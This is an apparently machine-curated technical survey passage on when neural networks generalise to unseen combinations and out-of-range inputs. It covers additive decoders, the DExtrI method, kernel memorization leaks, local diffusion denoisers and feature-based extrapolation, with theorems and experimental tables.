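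For a sum, the second condition is easy to meet, because any change in a component changes the output by the same amount. For a product of two components, each value of z₁ must occur with at least one z₂ for which φ₂ is not zero. For sprites, the front sprite may hide parts of the back one in some images, but each pixel of the back sprite must be visible in at least one image.

If both conditions hold, a model that uses the same rule C and matches f on the training distribution also matches it on the test distribution. The proof uses the chain rule,

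slope of f in z_k = (slope of C in φ_k) · (slope of φ_k in z_k).

The data give the left-hand side and C is known, so we can solve for the component's slope. We then integrate the slope, starting from a point where the model's component equals f's. The theorem assumes that such a point exists, though the experiments worked without anyone supplying one.

Adding up slopes works only along a path inside the support, so the support should also be in one piece. Wiedemer and colleagues do not list this condition. If the support is in separate pieces, even a sum may be undetermined on combinations that take one value from each piece, as with the two-piece weather graph.

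The theorem also requires a perfect fit on the training distribution and gives no bound for models with small errors. To see how trained networks behave, Wiedemer and colleagues compared a structured model of the sprites with an unstructured network of about the same size. Both took the ten numbers as input and produced the image. The table shows how much of the image variance each model explained over all combinations.

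| Training images | Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | Unstructured | 93.1% |
| All combinations | Structured | 95.7% |
| One sprite varies, the other stays at a base setting | Unstructured | −50.0% |
| One sprite varies, the other stays at a base setting | Structured | 95.1% |
| Sprites with fairly similar settings | Structured | 94.5% |
| Sprites with very similar settings | Structured | 58.9% |
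| Some positions never appear | Structured | 89.5% |

A negative value means the network did worse than always drawing the average image. This network explained 94.8% of the variance on combinations like those in training, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem.

The training data in the last two rows was chosen to break the conditions. In one, the sprites have very similar settings, so the front one always hides part of the back one. In the other, some positions never appear, and the errors are concentrated in those positions. In another version, each component also sets how transparent its pixels are. No training data can then meet the second condition, because the colour of a fully transparent pixel never affects the image. The structured model still explained 97.9% of the variance, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

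Sometimes a looser structure is enough. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) compares three models of simulated charged particles on new mixtures of familiar charges. An unstructured model scored 0.469, about chance. A model that applies one shared local law to every particle scored 0.896, and one that also multiplies charge by field scored 0.979. When the test reversed the sign of the charge, which put the charge outside the training range, only the model with the multiplication passed.

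Limiting how the parts interact can also replace exact knowledge of C. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes a theorem by Brady and colleagues for smooth, invertible functions. The theorem assumes that interactions between parts have limited order, so the function's slope with respect to one part is a polynomial of limited degree in the other. The polynomial's values in a small region determine it everywhere.

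### When one variable shifts more than another

In an additive model f(x) + g(y), one component may be much simpler than the other. For instance, f might be a straight line while g is a large network. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) show in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* that the simpler component can tolerate a larger shift in its variable.

Let e_f(x) and e_g(y) be the errors in the two components, and let m(y) be the average of e_f(x) in training for a given y. The total error is A + B, where

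A = e_f(x) − m(y) and B = e_g(y) + m(y).

For every y, A averages to zero in training, so A and B are uncorrelated and the training error is E_P[A²] + E_P[B²]. On the test distribution, (A + B)² is at most 2A² + 2B². B depends on y alone, so only the shift in y can increase its average square. This gives

test error ≤ 2·C_xy·E_P[A²] + 2·C_y·E_P[B²],

where C_xy is the largest ratio of test to training probability for x and y together and C_y is the largest ratio for y alone.

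If C_xy is 100, C_y is 2, E_P[A²] is 0.0001 and E_P[B²] is 0.01, the bound is 0.06. The folklore guarantee, which multiplies the whole training error by 100, gives 1.01.

The improvement depends on A being small, and most of the paper's theory is about when it is. If f has few parameters, the complexity of g affects A² only through a squared rate. In one case, ignoring constants and logarithms, B² falls like 1/n^(1/3) and A² like 1/n^(2/3), where n is the number of examples. With a million examples, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. The class of functions used for g must be rich enough to absorb m(y), the part of f's error that y can predict.

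Requiring C_xy to be finite would rule out unseen combinations, but Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues also replace it with a ratio that covers only the possible errors A, much as τ covers only differences between models in a class. If f is linear, this ratio can be finite even when C_xy is infinite.

They tested the idea on networks without additive structure too, calling a feature simpler if a network predicts it with less error on ID data. In photographs of birds, the background was simpler than the type of bird, and a classifier of bird types lost less accuracy when the mix of backgrounds changed than when the mix of birds did. This comparison is not entirely fair, because changing the mix of birds also changes the mix of correct answers. An experiment with a simulated robot arm avoids this problem. The mass of the object was simpler than the damping of the arm's joints, and the arm's success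 rate fell less when the masses became more varied than when the damping did.

### Learning interactions from single-variable data

Experiments that change one variable at a time seem to carry no information about interactions, since any multiple of x₁·x₂ is zero in all of them. DExtrI, the method that Šola and colleagues propose, gets around this by assuming that random variation enters the response in a particular way. For two drugs with doses x₁ and x₂, the simplest version is

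Y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + h(ε)),

where ε is standard normal noise and g is a curve. The first two terms are an additive model, and the third allows an interaction. Most models add noise after applying the curve, but here the noise goes in before it. The idea comes from engression, a method for extrapolating in a single variable.

For example, suppose the model has no f₁ or f₂, both β's are 1, h(ε) = ε and g is the exponential function. A patient on one unit of the first drug then has the response g(1 + ε). The median patient has ε = 0 and a response of g(1) = 2.7. A patient at the 84th percentile has ε = 1 and a response of g(2) = 7.4, which is also the median response to one unit of each drug. The model can therefore infer the typical response to the combination from the stronger responses to a single drug. An additive model of the medians would predict only 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 =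 4.4.

This reading of the data requires that the response always rises with ε, so that the 84th percentile of the response corresponds to the 84th percentile of the noise. If the response could also fall as ε rises, a strong response might come from either high or low noise. The noise must also be unbounded, so that its tails reach every point on the curve. In practice, the tails contain little data. In the example, learning g(4) from patients on one unit requires noise of at least 3, which about one patient in 740 has.

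Because the method relies on the spread of the responses, it has to fit their whole distribution. Training minimises

E|Y − T| − ½·E|T − T′|,

where T and T′ are two independent draws from the model for the same input. The first term rewards draws close to the data, and the second rewards spread. The total is lowest when the model's distribution matches the true one.

Šola and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, two models with the same distributions on all single-variable inputs also agree on every combination within the observed ranges. If there are several interaction terms, each must involve a different set of variables, and the noise in each must grow at a different rate. The curves must be sums of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, but they cannot be plain polynomials. The neural networks used in practice do not enforce all these conditions.

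Single-variable data cannot confirm that the noise enters before the curve. If the spread comes from measurement error instead, it carries no information about the combination, and DExtrI may infer an interaction that does not exist.

Šola and colleagues compared DExtrI with an additive network and an unstructured network. On two collections of drug tests, the models learned from results for single drugs and predicted results for combinations. On eight hyperparameter problems, the models predicted the error rate of a small neural network from five settings, such as its learning rate. Each problem had only 39 training observations, which varied one setting at a time. The table gives mean squared test errors for both drug collections and three of the eight hyperparameter problems.

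| Test | DExtrI | Additive | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil drug collection | 1.045 | 1.675 | 2.519 |
| ALMANAC drug collection | 0.820 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Hyperparameters, "credit_g" | 1.657 | 2.259 | 4.076 |
| Hyperparameters, "australian" | 3.480 | 3.575 | 8.544 |
| Hyperparameters, "blood_transfusion" | 3.381 | 3.120 | 2.651 |

On the O'Neil collection, DExtrI was clearly the best, but its predictions were still poor in absolute terms, on a scale where an error of 1 equals the variance of the training responses. On ALMANAC, the additive network was the best, and even the unstructured network did slightly better than DExtrI.

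DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of the eight hyperparameter problems, although it barely beat engression on one of them. On these seven, its error was 3% to 27% lower than the additive network's and one third to one half of the unstructured network's. The additive network alone achieved roughly three quarters or more of DExtrI's improvement over the unstructured network. Engression did best on the eighth problem, "blood_transfusion". Šola and colleagues attribute this to an unusually flat response, which leaves little interaction to model.

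The theorem does not explain the hyperparameter results well, because 39 observations spread over many settings give little information about the distribution at each setting. Šola and colleagues suggest instead that the loss may be more robust than squared error when data are scarce.

They also tested six ordinary datasets, training on the examples in which at most one variable was far from its typical value. DExtrI had the lowest average error on all six. The additive network sometimes did much worse than the unstructured one. When trained on 10% of the data from a gas turbine, DExtrI had an error of 1.28, compared with 7.48 for the unstructured network and 47.0 for the additive one.

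## When a network must find the parts itself

The methods in the previous section need inputs as separate variables. A weather station records temperature and rainfall as two numbers, but a photograph of the same day is a grid of pixel values, and no pixel holds the temperature or the rainfall. On such data, a network must also recover the underlying factors and prevent each component from using the factors that belong to other components.

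A mistake in the first task can undo the benefit of structure. Let w again be 1 on warm days and r be 1 on wet days, and suppose a network recovers their sum u = w + r and their difference v = w − r. This loses no information, but u is 0 or 1 on every western day and 2 on a warm, wet day. An unseen combination of w and r has become an out-of-range value of u, so an additive model g₁(u) + g₂(v) has no data for g₁(2).

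Solving the first task is not enough either. A network that has recovered w and r exactly can still feed both into one component, which may then contain any multiple of w·r.

### Images as sums of objects

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, address both tasks with a single constraint. They train two networks together. An encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training only rewards accurate reconstruction, so nothing tells the networks what the numbers should mean. The constraint is that the decoder splits the code into blocks, draws one image from each block and adds the images pixel by pixel:

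image = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + ...

In a picture of two balls, z₁ could be the position of one ball and z₂ the position of the other.

Suppose that the true images are also sums of this kind and that the networks reconstruct every training image perfectly. Under some further conditions, each learned block then holds the same information as exactly one true block. Three ambiguities remain:

- The blocks may come in a different order.
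- Within a block, the learned numbers may be any smooth, invertible function of the true ones. For example, a ball's position may appear in rotated or stretched coordinates.
- The components may differ from the true ones by constant images that cancel in the sum.

The main step of the proof is short if there are two blocks of one number each. Let a and b be the learned numbers, and treat the true factors z₁ and z₂ as functions of them. The learned decoder is additive, so the effect of a on the image does not depend on b, and the mixed second derivative of the image in a and b is zero. By the chain rule, the true decoder gives the same derivative as

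f₁′ · ∂²z₁/∂a∂b + f₁″ · (∂z₁/∂a)(∂z₁/∂b) + f₂′ · ∂²z₂/∂a∂b + f₂″ · (∂z₂/∂a)(∂z₂/∂b) = 0.

Each of f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ is a list of values, one per pixel. If none of these four lists is a weighted sum of the others, the equation holds only if all four multipliers are zero. In particular, (∂z₁/∂a)(∂z₁/∂b) = 0, so at any given point z₁ changes with a or with b but not both. The same is true of z₂.

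The condition on the four lists requires at least four pixel values, and a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288. The condition fails if the image changes linearly with the factors, because f₁″ and f₂″ are then zero. In that case, any invertible mixture of the factors fits equally well. The argument also works only point by point, so a could follow the first ball in one region of the data and the second ball in another. To exclude such a swap, Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the support is one connected piece and that no component produces the same image for two different inputs.

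Once the learned components match the true ones, the decoder is right for every combination of block values that it saw individually in training. If each ball was high in some training image, the decoder can draw both balls high, even if no training image showed them both high at once. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation.

They tested it on images of two balls that move up and down, with heights between 0 and 1. No training image had both balls above 0.5, so the data had the same layout as the weather table, but with a range of values in each cell. In two other datasets, the balls also moved sideways. The table shows how well the learned blocks predict the true ones, averaged over ten runs, where 100 is a perfect score.

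| Images | Additive decoder | Non-additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement, combinations seen in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Vertical movement, both balls high | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Movement in two directions, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Movement in two directions, dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors, so the reconstruction error would not have shown which one had found the balls. Only the additive decoder could draw an image with two balls high up.

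The theory doesn't cover images in which one object hides part of another, because such an image is not a sum. Lachapelle and colleagues removed these images from the two datasets that include sideways movement. Practical systems for finding objects usually handle overlap with masks that assign each pixel to an object, and these systems are not additive. Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem allows overlapping sprites, but it takes the position, shape and colour of each sprite as given.

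### Identifying factors by shifting them

*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* allows factors to interact and relies on the training data to separate them. The data are f(Z) plus noise, where Z consists of d independent, normally distributed factors. One dataset of this kind cannot identify the factors, because rotating Z leaves its distribution unchanged. A decoder that first rotates its input can therefore fit the data equally well using factors that are mixtures of the true ones.

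The extra training environments from the previous section solve this. Each one shifts the mean of a single factor, and the learner knows which one. A decoder with rotated factors would generally move the data in the wrong direction, so it no longer fits the data. The paper proves that a ReLU network trained on all the environments can eventually generate data with any set of factors shifted together, if f never stretches or shrinks distances by more than a fixed ratio.

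A decoder with interactions can be right on unseen combinations here because the factors are normally distributed, so no combination is strictly outside the support. But if there are 20 factors and each shift is 3 standard deviations, the chance that a training example has all 20 factors at 3 or above is less than 1 in 10⁵⁴. The theorem applies in the limit as the number of examples n goes to infinity and gives no rate at which the error falls. The proof also uses a very large network, whose width grows roughly like n⁵ for 20 factors and a decoder with two orders of smoothness.

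### What ordinary networks do without being told

Most networks have neither an additive decoder nor labelled shifts. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) work out how a standard network handles new combinations of parts without a built-in rule for combining them. Their theory is about kernel models, which compute fixed features of the input and train only the output layer. The random features model from Abbe and colleagues' experiments is one example, and some very wide networks behave almost like kernel models.

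A kernel model trained on inputs x₁, ..., xₙ has the form

f(x) = a₁·K(x, x₁) + ... + aₙ·K(x, xₙ),

where K measures how similar two inputs are. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that K depends only on how many components two inputs share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

We can split any such K into contributions, one for each set of values that the two inputs share. Adding these up over the training examples gives each set of values, such as "red" or "red and circle", a fixed amount, which is zero if no training example contains that set. The output for a new input is therefore the sum of the amounts for all the sets of values in it that appeared together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

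With two components, the model has no learned value for an unseen pair, so its prediction depends only on the values for the two components separately. A kernel model that can fit any table therefore fills the empty cells with sums, as an additive model does. But the sums may be wrong even when the truth is additive, because the model also learns values for the specific pairs in its training data. In the weather table, suppose the features give temperature and rainfall a weight of 0.4 each and their combination a weight of 0.2, and days that share neither value have zero similarity. The fit with the smallest weights then matches all three western cells but predicts 4.2% for warm, wet days, compared with 7% for the additive model. The kernel model has put part of the effect of warmth into a separate value for "warm and dry", which contributes nothing on a wet day.

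Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. They derive its size for a task in which every symbol stands for a hidden number and the model must add two of them. Training covers all pairs in which at least one symbol belongs to a small set of p symbols. If the hidden numbers average zero, both overall and within this set, the prediction for an unseen pair is the true sum multiplied by

m = p·S / (1 + (p − 2)·S),

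where S is the weight of a single component. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.86 for p = 3. If the features represent only single components, S is 0.5 and m is 1. In very deep random ReLU networks, nearly all the weight goes to the full combination, and the model becomes a lookup table.

Some tasks are out of reach for any sum. Suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that the model must output 1 for two items from the same group and 0 otherwise. If the four pairs below are all unseen, the model is additive on them, so

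f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C).

The correct outputs would make this 1 + 1 = 0 + 0. A kernel model of this kind therefore can't infer that A matches C from A matching B and B matching C. But it can learn an ordering, because the difference between two ranks is a sum.

In a third task, the context determines which of two features gives the answer. Each feature belongs to category 1 or category 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out one of the four combinations of categories.

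| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 (unseen) | 2 | 1 |

A sum over pairings of a context with a single feature can solve this task, since every such pairing appears in training. But answering "1" in context 1 and "2" in context 2 is right for two thirds of the training examples, and a model can memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong in the unseen row. The kernel models got either all or none of the unseen cases right, depending on the weights of their features.

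Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on images of digits and objects placed side by side. A conjunction-wise sum predicted the networks' outputs well. On the addition task, the outputs for unseen pairs were roughly proportional to the true sums but too small, and larger training sets reduced this shrinkage. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance. So ordinary networks behave somewhat like structured ones, at least on tasks that a sum can solve. The experiments do not cover large language models or networks that learn a different kind of computation.

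### Intermediate results that nobody records

A network could decide whether A matches C by first working out each item's group and then comparing the groups. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a network with such steps to be provably right on new combinations. The derivation has been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The condition consists of two principles.

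1. The steps in the network connect in the same way as the true steps of the task.
2. On the training data, each intermediate result in the network carries exactly the information of the true one. Different true values have different codes, and equal true values have the same code.

Both refer to a correct way of splitting the task into steps, where each step has received during training every input it will receive in testing.

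Li's example is the parity of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The training data includes every input except 100 and 110. The network computes an intermediate result h from the first two bits, then the output from h and the third bit. Suppose h can take only two values. The outputs for 000 and 010 differ, so h must differ for 00 and 01. The outputs for 101 and 001 also differ, so h must differ for 10 and 00. Since h has only two values, it must be the same for 10 and 01, so the output for 100 must equal the output for 010, which is 1, the correct answer. The same reasoning gives the correct output of 0 for 110.

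If h can take four values, the network may use a separate code for 10. In training, the second step then receives this code only when the third bit is 1, so the training data doesn't determine its output for 100. Encoding which of the first two bits was 1 does no harm on the training data, but it means that 100 gives the second step a combination it did not receive in training.

The proof that the condition is sufficient follows the steps in order. If the inputs to one step have familiar codes in a familiar arrangement, its output also has a familiar code, and so on up to the final answer.

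The necessity result is less impressive because Li assumes that a network can provably generalise only if each of its steps has received all its test inputs in training, "or an equivalent condition holds". Under the first option, a network that gets everything right automatically meets Li's condition, because its own steps count as the correct ones. The additive weather model needs the second option, because its last step adds the contributions of "warm" and "wet", which never occurred together in the western data. The check in Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the assumptions, but not how widely they apply.

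In practice, the designer must know the task's steps well enough to choose the architecture, and the training data must be varied enough to tell the true intermediate values apart. Regularisation must also remove the extra information, for example by penalising the entropy of each intermediate result. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, and it assumes that each step works on familiar inputs.

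### Local windows in image generators

Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, compute each output pixel from a limited window of input pixels, using the same rule at every position. This gives them a structure without any list of factors. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, by Kamb and Ganguli (2024), shows how this structure leads to new images.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Random noise can turn any image into any other, however rarely, so the training inputs cover the whole space. The best possible denoiser is therefore fixed for every input, with none of the freedom in the weather table. It averages the training images, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the noisy input. As the noise decreases, one training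 image gets nearly all the weight, so the model outputs a copy of that image instead of making a new one.

A network with a small window cannot compute this average. Kamb and Ganguli derive the best denoiser that is local and applies the same rule everywhere. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch from every training image, and gives a training patch the weight

exp(−‖noisy patch − s · training patch‖² / (2σ²)),

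divided by the total of these weights. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and s is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the image. The denoiser then moves the pixel towards the weighted average of the patches' central pixels. Distant pixels can follow patches from different images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

In the simplest example, the training set has one black image and one white image, and the windows are 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel in a finished image is then black or white, matching the majority colour of the window centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, since six of the nine pixels in each window match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide do not. An enormous number of patterns satisfy the rule in an ordinary-sized image, although the training set has only two images.

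Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula's images with those of trained networks, one by one, from the same starting noise. They adjusted only the window size at each stage. For one common convolutional design, the median r² between formula and network was between 0.90 and 0.96 on four datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduces a well-known error, in which trousers have the wrong number of legs. In the last stages the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so two distant regions can each develop into a leg without information about how many there already are. For a network with attention, which connects distant parts of the image, the median r² was lower, at 0.77. A formula that only copies training images reached 0.48.

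*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar formula for images whose pixels take one of K levels and whose noise replaces pixels with random levels. With eight levels and noise applied to half the pixels, each mismatched pixel divides a training patch's weight by 9. On small photographs with eight levels, the formula and the trained network gave the same most likely pixel value 92% of the time for 3-by-3 windows and 82% for 7-by-7 windows. There are about 134 million possible 3-by-3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7-by-7 patches, but 5,000 training images contain about 5 million. As the window grows, the components become less restricted and the data cover a smaller share of their possible inputs, so the network can depart further from the formula.

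The training data, as well as the architecture, may contribute to the small windows. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, also relies mostly on nearby pixels. The paper attributes this to correlations between pixels in the training images.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, with three stages of downsampling, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four stages, which had a larger window, mostly copied training images, and one with two stages produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces without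 changing the window size. Since all the versions had the same training images, the statistics of those images cannot explain the differences, and window size cannot explain the blurring. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its architecture suits the images it must produce.

### Objects in requested places

Users of image generators usually ask for particular things, so the network must also work out which part of the request matters for which part of the image. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained networks on computer-generated scenes of one to three objects, along with their locations, and then requested scenes with more than three. No training scene had that many objects, but each location was familiar, so a network that treated locations separately could succeed.

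The architecture and images were the same in all three versions, which differed only in how the network received the locations.

| How the network receives the locations | Most objects it could place |
|---|---|
| A grid that marks every object | 7 |
| A grid that marks one object, chosen at random | 2 |
| A list of coordinates for every object | 3 |

In the successful network, each part of the image depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby marks. In the other two, parts depended on distant marks or did not respond to the marks at all. Bradley also proves that separate regions of an image are independent and each respond to one condition if and only if the ideal denoiser for each region needs only that region's pixels and condition.

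To test whether locality was the cause, Bradley rebuilt the second network so that each pixel could depend only on nearby pixels and marks. With the same training data, its limit rose from 2 objects to 9. A similar change raised the third network's limit from 3 to 9. This is good evidence that ignoring irrelevant conditions can produce the generalisation, at least in scenes where the objects hardly affect each other.

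The evidence from large image generators is much weaker. In SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, each word of a request had nearly the same influence everywhere in the image, and the model rarely put three animals in the requested places. A style such as watercolour affects every pixel, so the network could only separate it from other concepts in its internal features. Bradley found that concepts of the same kind, such as two animals, had features 1.4 to 1.6 times as similar as concepts of different kinds. But the ratio was already 1.42 for raw pixels, and features that aren't separated could also pass this test.

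### Reusable steps in language-model reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the parts to recover are the steps. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, such as substituting an expression into an equation, from routing, which selects the earlier result a skill uses. They ask how the two usual stages of post-training help to separate these modules. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, and the second is reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones.

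Worked solutions contain the modules but may always combine them in the same way. If a certain substitution always follows a certain rearrangement, the data are consistent with either two modules or one. Reinforcement learning can help because the model's own attempts vary. Suppose 10% of attempts include a certain step, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 20% without it. The step then appears in 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18) = 25% of successful attempts, so training on those attempts makes it more common. But reward cannot reinforce a step the model never tries.

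Kong and colleagues prove that the modules are identifiable, apart from their labels, if different modules leave different traces in the text and each context allows only a few choices. The recovered modules then work in new arrangements if the training data included each local connection between them. It is hard to check whether ordinary reasoning text meets these conditions, so the experiments use artificial tasks in which a model applies a series of transformations to a string of letters.

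In these tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning on compound problems handled single transformations as accurately as models trained on them directly, and also solved new combinations. Models did best when the worked solutions covered every module and reinforcement learning concentrated on combinations missing from those solutions. If reinforcement learning left out a module, adding combinations that used it fixed the gap, but adding examples of the module alone did not. These models also had to learn how to connect the parts, whereas an additive model has a fixed combining rule.

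## Inputs outside the range of values seen in training

Splitting a function into parts does not help when the input to one part is outside the range seen in training. If no western day was hotter than 38 degrees, we can add c·ReLU(temperature − 38) to the additive model's f₁(temperature) without changing any prediction on the training data. This changes f₁(45) by 7c, so we can give f₁(45) any value by choosing c.

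To learn anything about f₁(45), we have to restrict the form of f₁ itself. Some restrictions determine the value exactly, and others only narrow it to an interval.

### Features that bring inputs back into range

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of tanh units on noiseless values of sin(x) between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. They then trained an identical network on two features, sin x and cos x, instead of x. They also tried TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that receives the training examples as input, so its weights never changed. The errors below are average absolute errors as a percentage of the average absolute value of the true output. Always predicting zero would give an error of 100%.

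| Model | Input | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and x and x + 2π give the same point. For example, the test input 7 has the same features as 7 − 2π ≈ 0.717, which is inside the training range. The point goes round the circle once as x goes from π to 3π, just as it does from −π to π. So if the inputs are evenly spread over each range, the features have the same distribution in training and testing, and the folklore guarantee holds with C = 1.

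Using sin x and cos x as features means assuming that the true function repeats every 2π. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of sine nearly matches sine on the training range, but if the polynomial were the true function, the network's predictions would have an OOD error of 99.8%.

The sine task is also unusually easy, because the target is one of the features. In a harder task, the target was sin(x)·cos(2x) and the features were the sines and cosines of x and 2x. The target is a product of two features but not a weighted sum of them. Linear regression had an OOD error of about 82%, compared with 2.5% for a network.

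Suitable features can also help with images. Hospitals stain tissue samples differently, so images from a new hospital may contain colours absent from a classifier's training data. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in samples from three hospitals and scored how well it ranked tumour images above normal ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. It scored 0.998 on images from those hospitals and 0.754 on images from a new one. Redrawing every image with the same two stain colours, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the score at the new hospital to 0.984. Standardising the colour channels of each image instead gave 0.987, so the physical model was not essential.

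### Why the plain network fails on the sine

A tanh unit flattens out on both sides of its centre, so a finite network of such units approaches a constant far from the data, whereas a ReLU network continues in a straight line. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that networks of tanh or sigmoid units approach a constant exponentially fast. If such a network is fitted to a sine wave, its predictions eventually become wrong outside the training range, because the wave keeps oscillating.

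Dakhmouche and Gorji also tried summing several sigmoid networks of different depths. This reduced the mean squared extrapolation error on a sine from 1.172 to 0.082, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh function, which, unlike a sine, levels off. On electricity data, the improvement was 23% for the shortest test window and 1% for the longest. A sum of sigmoid networks must itself approach a constant, so this design can at best postpone the failure.

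### When the right features are not enough

Logarithms are a common choice of feature, but unlike the circle they do not bring new inputs back into range. Aguilar and colleagues show this with Kepler's third law. If a planet's distance a from its star is in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the star's mass M is in solar masses, the planet's orbital period T in years satisfies

log T = 1.5·log a − 0.5·log M.

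They trained models on 1,881 known planets with a below 0.5 and tested them on 481 planets further out.

| Input | Model | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and M | Network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a and log M | Network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| log a and log M | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

A planet with a = 5 has a larger log a than any planet in training, so the network's input is still out of range. Linear regression extrapolates in a straight line, which is correct here because the law is linear in the logarithms. Its fitted coefficients were 1.493 and −0.493. This is an easy test, though, because astronomers usually use the same law to calculate a planet's distance from its period.

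TabPFN has the same difficulty when it is given logarithms. Aguilar and colleagues trained it on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2, then tested it for x between 2 and 10. When both input and output were converted to logarithms, its out-of-distribution error was 85.4%, compared with 3.2% for linear regression.

Taking the wrong logarithms can make predictions outside the training range far worse than taking none. When linear regression was fitted to the x² data using the logarithm of the output alone, its ID error was 3.2%, but its OOD error exceeded 9,999%. A straight line in this form is an exponential function of x, such as 4^(x−1). This function equals x² at 1 and 2 and stays close to it in between, but at x = 10 it is 262,144, while x² is 100.

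When there are several variables, the data must also cover their combinations. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on functions of d periodic variables and gave it the correct sine and cosine features for each variable. The network still needed roughly 4ᵈ training examples, which is 65,536 for eight variables.

Features that are only partly correct can also lead to poor predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. With four interacting variables, giving the correct features for only some of them led to OOD errors between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for no special features. In another test, features with a frequency 10% too low had an OOD error of 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact features. The features with the wrong frequency had a lower in-distribution (ID) error, 0.004 compared with 0.008, so an analyst comparing ID errors would have chosen them.

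Holding back the data nearest the edge of the range is a better way to choose features than holding back a random part. In 300 trials on the sine, this method always chose the sine and cosine features, while cross-validation chose them in 244 trials and a polynomial of degree 7 or 9 in the other 56. The method can work only if the right features are among the candidates and the candidates already differ noticeably near the edge. The second condition reflects Aguilar and colleagues' bound on choosing between two functions that nearly agree on the training data.

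### Knowing how a parameter enters

We may know how one quantity enters a physical law without knowing the rest of the law. For example, the electric force on a particle is proportional to its charge. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* uses such knowledge in networks that learn to simulate physical systems. If z is the state of the system and θ is a parameter such as charge or gravity, the rate of change is

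G(z; θ) = θ·g(z) + h(z).

The designer supplies this formula, and training finds g and h. If both are right for the states the simulation passes through, the model is right for any θ, however far from the training values.

Even with this formula, the training data may not determine g and h separately. Suppose that every training example has θ = 1 and that the rate in some state is 4. Then g = 3 and h = 1 fit the data, as do g = 1 and h = 3. At θ = −1, however, the first pair gives a rate of −2 and the second gives 2. Training on two values of θ would separate g from h. In the paper's test of reversed charges, the training charge was always +1, so the separation had to come from the rest of the design, in which the charge multiplies the whole coupling between particles and fields.

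This factored model and the local model did well on new mixtures of familiar charges, and only the unstructured model performed at chance. The local model applies one law to every particle, but an unrestricted network computes how that law depends on charge. The table shows how many of ten separately trained models of each kind passed when tested with the charge reversed.

| Test | Unstructured | Local, not factored | Factored |
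|---|---|---|---|
| Charge reversed, particles on a ring | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Charge reversed, particles on a grid | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The local model's score on new mixtures was just below the pass mark of 0.90, but the paper counts it as a pass. A new mixture is an unseen combination of particles with familiar charges. The local model applies the same learned law to each particle, so the law receives only familiar values.

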